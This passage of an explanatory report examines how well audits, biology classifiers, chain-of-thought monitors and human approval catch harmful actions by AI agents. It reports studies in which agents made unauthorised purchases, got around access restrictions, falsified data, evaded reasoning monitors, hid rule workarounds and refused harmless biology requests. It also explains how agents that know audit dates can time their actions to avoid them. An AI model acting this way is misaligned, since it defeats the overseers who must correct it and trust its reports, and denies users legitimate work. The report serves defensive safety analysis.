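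Audits also help to estimate the missing base rate. A random sample gives a fair estimate of the violations that auditors can recognise, but a risk-weighted sample needs correcting because it over-represents risky records. Suppose that auditors examine all 100 orders and 100 of the 900 other records, and find two harmful orders but no harmful records among the others. One per cent of the audited records are harmful, but the best estimate for all 1,000 records is two, or 0.2 per cent, so a laboratory that forgot the correction would overestimate the base rate fivefold.

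### How soon must an audit happen?

An audit can prevent harm only if it happens before the harm does. *Timely inspection and deterrence* defines the critical time as the interval within which inspectors must detect a violation for the agreement to achieve its purpose. For nuclear material, the IAEA bases its detection goals on the conversion time, which is the time needed to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. The table shows both, as listed in the IAEA's 2001 glossary.

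| Material | Conversion time | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure, unused compounds of these materials | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, and thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals are shorter for material closer to being usable in a weapon, although the one-month goal is longer than the time needed to convert plutonium metal. The agency may also allow longer goals in a country where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities. The IAEA's 2022 glossary keeps the same conversion times and still ties the frequency of most routine inspections to its detection goals.

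The enzyme agent's parcel arrives a week after the order, so the critical time is at most seven days, and less if the supplier won't cancel an order it has already shipped. If auditors examine all new orders once every 30 days, and the harmful order comes on a random day, they will see it before the parcel arrives about 23 per cent of the time (7/30). An agent that knows the audit dates can order just after an audit, so that the parcel always arrives before the next one.

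Unpredictable dates remove this advantage. If staff audit each day with a probability of one in 30, they do the same number of audits on average and have about a 21 per cent chance (1 − (29/30)⁷) of catching the order in time, whichever day the agent chooses. A daily probability of one in seven raises that chance to 66 per cent but costs more than four times as much. Only an audit at least every seven days guarantees that staff see the order before delivery.

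The IAEA also makes some nuclear inspections on random dates and at short notice. At some plants, the operator must send its production figures to a secure electronic mailbox almost as soon as it has them, so it has already committed to the figures when inspectors arrive to check them. An agent's log should likewise go straight to storage that the agent cannot edit, before anyone selects the records to audit.

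In the incidents of 2026, detection often came days or weeks after the agents acted. Monthly or even daily audits would be too slow for an agent that can copy a database in minutes. If an action does its damage at once, such as sending patients' records to a stranger, the check has to come before it.

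## How well are attempts to gain weapons-relevant capabilities caught?

Most safeguards against biological and chemical weapons are checks made before any harm occurs. Developers use them to deny people weapons-relevant capability, which is knowledge, material or access that would substantially help someone make or use a weapon of mass harm.

Suppose the enzyme agent's next order contains the gene for a dangerous toxin, either because the researcher asked for it or because the agent added it unasked. Developers and outside testers have published many results on users who ask for dangerous help. Published evidence on agents that act unasked comes mainly from hacking, coding and office work, and none of it appears to involve biological or chemical weapons.

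### The layers of protection

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. One of these models was ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites and use software. In the agent's July 2025 system card, OpenAI divided risky biology into three groups. "Weaponization" covered help unlikely to have any legitimate use. High-risk dual-use biology covered practical help with designing, modifying or growing organisms and viruses, which can serve vaccine research as well as weapons. Low-risk dual-use biology covered general explanations.

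OpenAI trained the model to refuse all weaponization requests and to give no detailed, practical help on dual-use topics. It also added two monitors that scanned the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and its final answers. The first, a fast classifier, passed anything related to biology to the second, a slower reasoning model, which decided whether the user could see it. Automated systems and human reviewers also looked for users to ban.

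GPT-6 Astra has similar layers. In higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the model's internal activity as it writes. If this activity suggests harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it. OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers to make a request that gets past one layer less likely to get past the next.

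Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. If they flag a request, an Opus model may answer it instead.

### ChatGPT agent in 2025

The card for ChatGPT agent gives separate results for the model and its monitors:

| What OpenAI tested | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own training | Prompts by testers with biosafety-relevant PhDs | 87.9% of responses safe |
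| The model's own training | Borderline and high-risk prompts resembling real use | 96.9% of responses safe |
| Fast classifier | Biology and other conversations | Caught 96.0% of biology; 73.7% of its flags were right |
| Reasoning monitor | Difficult biology cases, including some that an earlier version had missed | Caught 83.8% of risky content; 64.7% of its flags were right |

OpenAI chose difficult prompts, so these figures are not failure rates for ordinary use, but they give a rough idea of how the layers work together. The two monitors would together catch about 80 per cent of risky content (0.96 × 0.838) if their errors were independent. The model gave an unsafe response to 12.1 per cent of the expert testers' prompts, so about 2.4 per cent of those prompts would get past every layer (0.121 × 0.196). The real figure could be much higher if the layers share weaknesses.

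About a third of the reasoning monitor's flags in the test were wrong. Its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless conversations it wrongly flagged, depends on how many of the test conversations were harmless. The rate would be 46 per cent if half of the conversations were harmful and 5 per cent if a tenth were.

OpenAI expected that anyone trying to make a weapon would have to question the model repeatedly over weeks or months, which would give monitors more chances to catch them. If each harmful request had an independent 80 per cent chance of being flagged, ten in a row would go unflagged only about once in 10 million attempts. But the requests are not independent, because a user who finds wording that avoids a flag can use it again.

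OpenAI tested this last layer by running two days of its expert testers' conversations through its enforcement process. The process flagged every active tester for human review, and staff banned their accounts. This is encouraging, but the testers were trying to extract as much dangerous content as possible. Someone who mixed a few harmful questions into months of ordinary work might be harder to notice.

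Another study tested whether the whole system gave novices much help. People with scientific training outside biology took two 60-minute quizzes on producing dangerous biological material, one with ChatGPT agent and one without it. On a toxin, the average score was 50.5 per cent with the agent and 44.7 per cent without it. On anthrax, it was 36.9 per cent with the agent and 37.8 per cent without it. OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

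Government bodies also tested the safeguards. OpenAI gave AISI safeguard prototypes, versions of the models without some guardrails, internal policies, and the monitors' reasoning. This access makes the testing more demanding, since an ordinary attacker would have none of it.

### GPT-6 Astra in 2026

OpenAI and SecureBio tested how GPT-6 Astra responds to biological requests. OpenAI tested the model alone, using prompts from real use, expert attacks and synthetic data. SecureBio ran its own test, BioTIER, on a version with safeguards.

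| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: safe responses to severe requests | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| OpenAI: safe responses to dual-use requests | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| OpenAI: harmless requests not refused | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| SecureBio: harmful requests refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| SecureBio: harmless requests allowed | 99.0% | 95.3% |

Astra is better than Sol at refusing harmful requests in both sets of tests, but worse at allowing harmless ones. In OpenAI's test, Astra's rate of wrongful refusals was 2.2 per cent, compared with 1.1 per cent for Sol.

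SecureBio found that 82.9 per cent of severe requests were refused, compared with 99.8 per cent in OpenAI's results, even though adding safeguards should have raised the rate. The two organisations most likely used different requests, and SecureBio may expect a model to refuse some that OpenAI's policy allows. SecureBio also noted in its earlier assessment of Sol that the answers a model gives vary in risk, so the remaining 17.1 per cent were not all dangerous. A laboratory that saw only OpenAI's figure would probably have too much confidence in the safeguards.

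The precision of that figure also depends on the size of the test. One unsafe response in 500 prompts and 20 in 10,000 would both give a safe-response rate of 99.8 per cent, but the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the failure rate would be 1.1 per cent in the smaller test and 0.3 per cent in the larger one.

SecureBio's figures show that a small gain in detection can come with many more wrongful refusals. Suppose users send 100,000 biology requests, 10 of them harmful, and Astra and Sol perform as they did on BioTIER. Astra would refuse 8.3 of the harmful requests on average and Sol 6.6, but Astra would also refuse about 4,700 harmless ones, compared with 1,000 for Sol. That is about 2,200 extra wrongful refusals for each extra harmful request refused. The trade could be worthwhile if one answer might lead to a pandemic, but it would be much harder to defend if an attacker needed dozens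 of answers and reviewers would notice the account long before the attacker got them.

An agent has to act safely as well as reply safely. OpenAI reports that Astra, when given tools, also handles harmful requests more safely than Sol, such as requests for help planning a violent attack. Outside testers have continued to find weaknesses in developers' weapons safeguards, although four private organisations that tested Astra's found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious weakness.

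Anthropic has published less data that outsiders can use to calculate a detection rate. It concluded that catastrophic risks from deploying Claude Opus 4.8 remained low with its current safeguards. It also judged that Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited help to people who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons, but was less certain about people who already had expertise. Both judgements are about overall risk, which can be low because safeguards catch almost everything or because the model has little dangerous help to give. A laboratory relying on the safeguards would need to know which of these explains the low risk.

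### Why legitimate biology looks like weapons work

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples of the overlap between beneficial and harmful research. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a medicine for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for help with either step could come from a drug company or from someone planning to poison people, who would have good reason to pose as a drug company.

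A classifier that reads only the request lacks some of the most useful evidence, such as whether the user works in a licensed laboratory, whether a safety committee has approved the project, and what will happen to the product. Better training can help it recognise the subject of a request more accurately, but not what the user intends.

Anthropic responded by blocking almost all biology requests when it launched Fable 5, including many that were almost certainly harmless. It then rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted experts, and trained the classifier on new examples. In its own tests, this cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85 per cent.

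Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still "generally" catches harmful and dual-use research requests, but that doesn't specify a detection rate. Anthropic attributes the 85 per cent figure to the classifier being better at telling requests apart, though a higher alarm threshold could also explain it.

Patients and students gained most from the change, because they can now ask about symptoms, test results and basic biology with fewer interruptions. Professional researchers gained less, because in August 2026 Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, which answered them but had less biological ability. Anthropic acknowledged that this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

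A wrongful block can do more harm to an agent's user than to a chatbot's. If the enzyme agent loses access to the stronger model halfway through a project, the weaker one may have to continue a design it handles less well. The researcher could rephrase the task, repeat the work by hand or switch to an open model with no safeguards. Too many wrongful blocks might therefore push legitimate work to where nobody monitors it, though none of these tests measured how often that happens.

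### Vetted access

Developers can recover some of the missing evidence by checking who the user is. OpenAI was already planning a vetted access programme when it released ChatGPT agent. Its current programme, Trusted Access for Biology Research, accepts organisations after checking them and their intended use. Accepted organisations can get help with some dual-use work that OpenAI blocks for the public, such as troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus. OpenAI still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards.

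Vetting works partly by lowering the share of requests that are harmful. In the earlier example, Astra refused about 570 harmless requests for every harmful one. If only one in 100,000 requests from vetted users were harmful, rather than ten in 100,000, the same safeguards would refuse about 5,700 harmless requests for every harmful one. Strict blocking therefore makes much less sense for vetted users, if the vetting works.

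The main risks are that someone steals a vetted account or that a trusted employee misuses one. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that the system's safety would depend partly on participants' security. Vetting also favours large institutions with compliance staff, so a student or independent researcher with a good project may find it harder to qualify.

Vetting a laboratory also does not show what its agent aims to do. If the developer loosens safeguards for the laboratory's researchers, it loosens them for the agent too, and any filter it removes can no longer stop the agent from acting unasked.

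### When nobody asked

OpenAI's threat model for biology lists autonomous agents among the possible attackers, along with lone individuals, groups, states and insiders. But OpenAI's description of its biological safeguards is mostly about users who keep asking for dangerous help. Its cyber safeguards explicitly cover harm that Astra starts without being asked.

OpenAI's main alignment tests measure whether a model breaks rules or deceives people, but none gives the model an opportunity to seek biological or chemical weapons capability unprompted. Their results are still the best available evidence on how Astra behaves when nobody has asked it to do something dangerous.

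| Unrequested behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Made an unauthorised transaction in simulated office work, without a confirmation policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| The same, with a policy on when to ask the user for approval | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Tried to get around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Falsified data in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |
| Drew a flag for serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

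The transaction test is closest to the enzyme agent's situation, because the model could buy something that nobody had authorised. OpenAI had made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions complicated, so many of the failures may have been mistakes. Every task also had a safe solution. A 4.3 per cent rate under these conditions is a good reason for a laboratory to check its agent's orders, but it does not measure how often the agent would order a pathogen.

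Coding work gives the lowest rates. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its employees' past work and simulated how Astra and Sol would have continued them. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, not counting any it missed. Astra had fewer flags than Sol overall but more for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys. Credentials give access that could matter in a weapons case, but in the coding tasks they usually have much more ordinary uses.

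Clear instructions can greatly reduce unrequested attacks. In AISI's simulated hacking challenges, Astra attacked targets on the internet in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A laboratory could tell its agent exactly which materials it may order, but a failure rate of 2 in 500 would still be too high if each failure could release a dangerous organism.

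These rates measure how often a model misbehaves, not whether anyone would catch it. The evidence on detection also comes from outside biology. In a hacking test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target because the model rarely did so on its own. A monitor that could see the model's reasoning and actions caught every successful attack. But an unnecessary DNA sequence in a long order may be harder to spot than an attack on a computer system, because it can look like routine work.

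In one test of hidden misbehaviour involving weapons-relevant knowledge, OpenAI told its models to do badly on questions about dangerous capabilities. The first layer of its production monitor caught almost none of the deliberate failures. The test measured how well the monitor caught models hiding knowledge rather than seeking it, but it suggests that a monitor can perform well on blatant attacks and very badly when the only evidence is a wrong answer.

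OpenAI now runs a separate monitor for misalignment when customers use Astra with tools. It looks for signs that the agent is exceeding its instructions, such as transferring sensitive data without permission, and can pause or end a conversation. OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes, because it runs alongside the agent instead of approving each action first. Through some technical connections, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot stop the agent automatically, so a laboratory would need to know which connection its software uses before relying on the monitor to halt an order.

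### Do the results on users carry over to agents?

Some safeguards against harmful users probably also work when the agent acts harmfully on its own. A monitor that scans tool calls for dangerous biology may recognise a toxin gene whether the researcher or the agent chose it. Other safeguards depend on there being a harmful user and would lose much of their value without one.

| Safeguard | Evidence from users' requests | What changes if the agent acts unasked |
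|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe requests in OpenAI's test | There is no harmful request to refuse |
| Content monitor | ChatGPT agent's reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of difficult cases | The tool calls remain visible, but the user's messages look innocent |
| Account bans | Staff banned every active tester in a two-day trial | The account holder has done nothing wrong |
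| Vetted access | Developers check the institution and its purpose | The agent may have a different purpose |

The content monitor is the safeguard most likely to carry over to cases where nobody asked the agent to seek these capabilities, but even its detection rate could fall. OpenAI built the difficult test for ChatGPT agent from prompts and responses, whereas in these cases the monitor might receive only a sequence, a catalogue number and a delivery address. In a biology laboratory, the monitor also could not flag activity by its subject, because almost all of the agent's work there involves biology.

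An action that nobody requested should, in one respect, be easier to catch than one a user requested. If a user asks for a toxin, the monitor has to judge whether the purpose is legitimate. If an agent orders a toxin for a project on cold-water detergents, the monitor can check the order against the researcher's instructions and see that nobody asked for it. This comparison works best for narrow tasks, because an agent told to "investigate anything promising" could justify almost any order.

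Developers could measure both unknown rates with harmless stand-ins. To find out how often the enzyme agent seeks dangerous material unasked, they could add a fictitious restricted item that is useless for the project to the supplier's catalogue and count how often the agent tries to get it. To find out how often the monitor catches such attempts, they could instruct a copy of the agent to order the item and hide that instruction from the monitor. OpenAI already tests its monitors this way with sabotage in coding tasks.

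The first test would work only if the agent did not recognise it as a test. In the second, a copy told to misbehave may do so differently from an agent pursuing its own aim, so a high detection rate for the copy would not guarantee the same rate for a misaligned agent.

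## What does an agent's written reasoning reveal?

If the enzyme agent adds an unfamiliar DNA sequence to an order, the order form shows what the agent is ordering but not why. The agent's chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes before it answers or acts, may show the reason. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading this text together with the tool calls can be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and final answers. But the text may omit the real reason for an action, and recent models can do more without writing out their reasoning.

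### Why a model writes down its plans

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to expect a harmful plan to appear in a model's written reasoning. The task may be too hard for the model to do without writing, or the model may simply tend to write its reasoning out.

Models need to write out long reasoning because of the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models. A Transformer produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. To choose each token, it passes information through a fixed series of layers in one direction. Results from a late layer can reach an earlier one only through the text, which the model rereads before choosing the next token, so the text serves as working memory. If a model could do 100 successive steps of reasoning before writing a token, a plan that took 1,000 such steps would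 have to pass through the text at least nine times.

Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe harms probably require written reasoning, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection. In those cases, a monitor could read the plan before the agent carried it out and, if it could block tool calls, stop the agent. Other dangerous actions take hardly any thought. For example, an agent with an ordering account could buy a toxin from a catalogue in a single tool call.

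Models often write out their reasoning even when they may not need to. Korbak and colleagues note that when models cheated during training or obeyed instructions hidden in a website, they often said so in their reasoning, with phrases such as "Let's hack". It is unclear how much of this the models needed to write and how much they wrote out of habit, which a change in training could remove.

Overseers can also use an agent's written reasoning to interpret behaviour they already know about. OpenAI reports that in a subset of AISI's simulations likely to make GPT-6 Astra attack targets outside its task, the model's reasoning considered the task's limits every time, so it had not simply overlooked them. In 50.6 per cent of samples at the highest effort setting, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs in Astra's reasoning that the model suspected it was being tested. Partly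 for this reason, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

### Faithfulness and legibility

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what drove the answer, and legible if a reader can understand it. Suppose the enzyme agent always picks the first supplier on its list but writes that it chose the one with the fastest delivery. This explanation is legible but not faithful, which the laboratory could discover by reversing the list and seeing whether the agent's choice changed. If the agent instead compares prices and delivery times in its own abbreviated code and follows the result, the text is faithful because it drove the choice, but nobody in the laboratory can read it.

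A chain of thought can be useful without being completely faithful. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A reader who knows that step can still follow the working. The paper therefore focuses on monitorability, which is how well a monitor can predict something about an agent's behaviour from the evidence it sees. The enzyme agent could leave out most of its arithmetic and still be easy to monitor if it always wrote down why it was ordering each item.

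### The hint experiments

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' explanations give the real reasons for their answers. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with hints that pushed the model towards a particular answer. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was (A). Across 13 kinds of task, the hints lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models defended their wrong answers with plausible arguments, and mentioned the hint in only 1 of the 426 explanations the researchers reviewed.

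Those models reasoned in writing only because the prompt told them to. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar experiment on models trained to reason before answering. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user favoured one answer. When a model switched to the suggested answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. The rate was often lower for particular kinds of hint, and *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) gives the study's range as 1 to 20 per cent.

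A monitor that relied on Claude's written reasoning to mention a hint would have missed about three quarters of the cases in which the hint changed Claude's answer. But a model can follow a hint with almost no reasoning, so these experiments are weak evidence about long plans. Korbak and colleagues object that most tests of faithfulness use simple questions and do not separate what a model needs to write from what it tends to write.

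### Measuring monitorability in 2026

Newer measurements of faithfulness vary widely. In *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), faithfulness ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across 12 openly available models, according to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*. A model's training method predicted its faithfulness better than its size did. Some of the variation between studies may come from how they measure faithfulness. According to *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), the result can change with the classifier that decides whether reasoning counts as faithful.

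One low-effort method is to ask a capable language model to grade the agent's written reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes grading legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer). However, a grader may give high marks to a complete and convincing argument that played no part in the agent's choice.

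OpenAI instead tests whether a monitor reaches the right verdict. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind its tests, combines the detection rate d and the false-alarm rate f in one score:

g-mean² = d(1 − f)

A monitor that catches 90 per cent of cases and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others scores 0.81. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0. The score is useful for comparing models, but it hides differences that matter when harmful actions are rare. If the false-alarm rate fell from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the score would rise only from 0.81 to 0.90, although investigators would have a hundredth as many false alarms to check.

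Random variation can also distort the score. In some of OpenAI's tests, a model answers each question 30 times with a hint and 30 times without. A hint with no effect will sometimes seem to have one by chance, and the monitor then gets a poor score for failing to detect an influence that was never there. Guan and colleagues found that this explained an apparent fall in monitorability late in one training run. They now use some of the answers to decide whether a hint had an effect and the rest to score the monitor.

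### What OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reported a substantial fall in chain-of-thought monitorability when it released GPT-6 Astra. In its tests, Astra did a task and GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done. OpenAI varied what the monitor could see and ran the same tests on Sol's own work.

| What the monitor could see | Astra's monitorability compared with Sol's |
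|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap when the reasoning was long |
| Actions and final answers only | Higher |
| Reasoning, actions and answers | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the fall came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was shorter, more often empty or nearly empty, and often missing the evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared long pieces of reasoning of similar length, the gap largely closed in several tests.

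In other tests, Astra's written reasoning was still unfaithful, as in the hint experiments. When a health question included a patient's opinion, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Legibility was a milder problem. In coding tasks that were impossible to complete within the rules, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while Sol more openly described bypassing the rule.

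Astra's higher score for actions and final answers reflects a real improvement in some tests, where its final answers mentioned the hint more often. In another test, Astra scored better only because it was worse at hiding a violation.

Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. OpenAI cites AISI results suggesting that the length of task Astra can handle this way, measured by how long the task takes a person, may have grown about tenfold. Korbak and colleagues' argument that hard tasks require written reasoning still applies, but fewer tasks are now hard enough to require it.

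Controllability is a model's ability to follow instructions about its own reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. Low controllability is reassuring because a model that cannot follow such instructions may also be unable to disguise a plan. OpenAI published a study of this ability in March 2026, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that success rates in the study ranged from 0.1 to 36.1 per cent across more than 13 models, with most below 10 per cent.

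Six months later, OpenAI compared pieces of reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.5 followed the instruction in 1.7 per cent of them, Sol in 16.1 per cent and Astra in 60.9 per cent. The reassurance from March therefore no longer applies to OpenAI's leading models. Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI instructed it to, but OpenAI found no sign that it could conceal reasoning that a task required it to write. Zvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

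OpenAI treats reading the reasoning as one of several layers of protection. Its production monitor for Astra also receives the tool calls and their results, and the company is looking into alternatives, such as monitors that read a model's internal activity. OpenAI says there is no substitute for the model itself being aligned. It also says it will not accept a further fall in monitorability beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that good behaviour in training carries over to new situations.

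OpenAI's later study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026), gives little reason to expect the fall to reverse by itself. It examined two indirect signs of low monitorability, a model's control over its written reasoning (controllability) and its ability to work without that reasoning. Better initial training on text and some changes in architecture improved the ability to work without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models could both increase controllability. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. But neither sign proves deception, and Inc. Russia reports that in some of the tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitoring.

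### Why developers hide the reasoning from graders

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's work, and training makes whatever scored well more likely. OpenAI tries not to put strong pressure of this kind on the chain of thought. The simplest way is to give the grader the result but not the reasoning behind it.

Suppose a developer penalised the enzyme agent whenever its reasoning mentioned ordering from an unapproved supplier. The agent could avoid the penalty by stopping such orders or by placing them without mentioning them. The grader would give both the same score, so the training could remove the evidence of the orders without stopping them.

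Reasoning can still come under pressure to look good when it is hidden. Korbak and colleagues note that the same parts of a model often produce both the reasoning and the final answer, so training the answers to look good may also tidy up the reasoning. Developers who read the reasoning to find and fix cheating can also create pressure over several rounds of training, by favouring models whose cheating does not show in it. Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend showing the reasoning to users, because developers who feared embarrassment might then train it to look safe.

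Training that rewards only correct answers may also make a model's written reasoning less faithful. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a 2026 finding that such training lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points without reducing accuracy. OpenAI is fairly confident that grading put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, yet Astra became better able to control its reasoning during reinforcement learning. Not grading the reasoning therefore removes one known risk but does not guarantee that the reasoning stays informative.

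*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a way to train a model's reasoning deliberately, by rewarding a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. The method uses no monitor, so the model can't learn to satisfy one. It improved monitorability in all three models tested, which earlier training had made less monitorable. Nobody has shown that it would work on a model like Astra. It may also miss motives, because reasoning can predict exactly what an agent will order without giving the order's real purpose.

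### Is readable reasoning worth a loss of performance?

Readable reasoning can be slower and more expensive. According to Inc. Russia, earlier OpenAI research found that a smaller model with long reasoning can sometimes match a more powerful model with short reasoning. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power to reach the same result. A developer might also have to give up a new, better-performing architecture that does more of its reasoning internally.

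Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, thinks developers should not make models harder to monitor. In *Red Alert* (2026), he responded to a news report that OpenAI was using a technique that made models reveal less of their reasoning, and pointed out that better monitoring might have prevented the Hugging Face attack. *Astra is hard to monitor* adds that OpenAI has no promising replacement ready for reading models' reasoning, and predicts that within a year this method will very probably no longer meet OpenAI's current needs.

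Korbak and colleagues are more flexible. They suggest that a developer whose model becomes less monitorable during training might return to an earlier version. But they would accept a small loss of monitorability for a dramatic improvement in alignment, and they warn that an unconditional promise to preserve today's readable reasoning could rule out better safety methods. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote their paper. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that the paper asked developers to report changes of this kind. In its system card, OpenAI did report the fall in monitorability.

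OpenAI justified releasing Astra partly on the grounds that it did better than Sol in alignment tests. If those tests are reliable, a model that behaves better and writes less could be safer overall. But some of the tests depend on the written reasoning. In the simulated coding tasks, OpenAI identified misbehaviour from the model's chain of thought, and Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Part of that improvement could come from Astra writing less that a monitor could flag. Tests that check only what a model did, such as whether it attacked a planted target, do not have this problem.

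The right balance between readable reasoning and speed or cost may also depend on the agent's tools. If readable reasoning tripled computing costs, the cost of preparing an enzyme order might rise from £2 to £6. A laboratory placing 30 orders a month would pay an extra £120, which is little compared with the harm one dangerous order could do. A company answering 10 million simple questions a month at a penny each would pay an extra £200,000 for much less protection. Developers could therefore keep a more readable model, or a setting with longer reasoning, for agents with dangerous tools even if they chose speed elsewhere.

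### Why an alarming passage is stronger evidence than none

Suppose a laboratory network's agents place a million orders, of which 1,000 are harmful. The agents write openly about a harmful purpose in their reasoning for 30 per cent of the harmful orders, and their reasoning wrongly gives that impression for 0.01 per cent of the harmless ones. A monitor that flags such reasoning would flag about 300 harmful orders and 100 harmless ones. A flagged order would therefore have a 75 per cent chance of being harmful, up from 0.1 per cent before anyone read the reasoning.

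The other 700 harmful orders are among the roughly 999,600 whose reasoning contains no alarming passage, so an order without such a passage still has a 0.07 per cent chance of being harmful. Finding an alarming passage multiplies the probability that an order is harmful by 750, while finding none reduces it by less than a third. Finding none is weaker evidence because a model can easily have a harmful purpose without writing about it, whereas it rarely writes about one it doesn't have.

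Innocent reasoning would be much better evidence if a harmful purpose almost always showed in what the model wrote. If 99 per cent of harmful orders came with an alarming passage, an order without one would have only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful. Alarming passages might be nearly that common in long, difficult plans, because the model has to write down part of its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues warn that innocent reasoning is not strong evidence of safety when a model can do the task without writing. Research covered in Brodsky's *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (2026) suggests that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong, as it would be in the laboratory if a harmful sequence looked like routine work on the order form.

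An agent's reasoning can look alarming even when the agent hasn't misbehaved. In OpenAI's coding tests, the monitor sometimes suspected Sol of cheating because Sol's reasoning contained shortcuts that it had tried and then removed. If the enzyme agent writes that it could save money by using an unapproved supplier, the laboratory should hold the order and check which supplier the agent chose.

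## How reliable is human approval?

If the laboratory holds a suspicious order, a person has to decide whether to release it. Many safeguards for AI agents likewise leave the final decision to a person, such as a researcher who approves purchases or an engineer who answers alarms. Their judgement adds protection only if they can recognise a harmful action and have time to look for one.

### Three ways to oversee an agent

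A person can approve each action in advance, watch the agent and interrupt it, or review its work afterwards.

| Form of oversight | What the person must know | What time it takes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Enough to judge that action, such as whether a DNA sequence belongs in the project | Minutes per action, while the agent waits | Too many requests wear out the person's attention |
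| Supervision with power to interrupt | What normal work looks like at every stage | Continuous attention and a fast reaction | The agent may act before the person can stop it |
| Review afterwards | Enough to reconstruct what the agent did | As long as the case needs | It comes too late for irreversible harm |

Human approval is practical for the enzyme agent's orders, because reviewing 30 orders a month at ten minutes each takes only five hours. Approving every tool call would be impractical if the agent made 2,000 a day, because the researcher would need almost 17 hours a day to spend 30 seconds on each.

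A researcher watching the screen could stop the agent from spending a day on misguided design work, but probably couldn't stop an order that it sends in under a second. A later review gives a biologist time to study one sequence for an hour or ask a colleague about it, but if the review happens a week after the order, the parcel has already arrived.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated recommendations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which participants followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when the automation was present.

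In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how well people correct an AI system's suggestions. They gave 2,784 people in the United States ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, though the researchers had prepared it themselves. Participants had to say whether the figure was right. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

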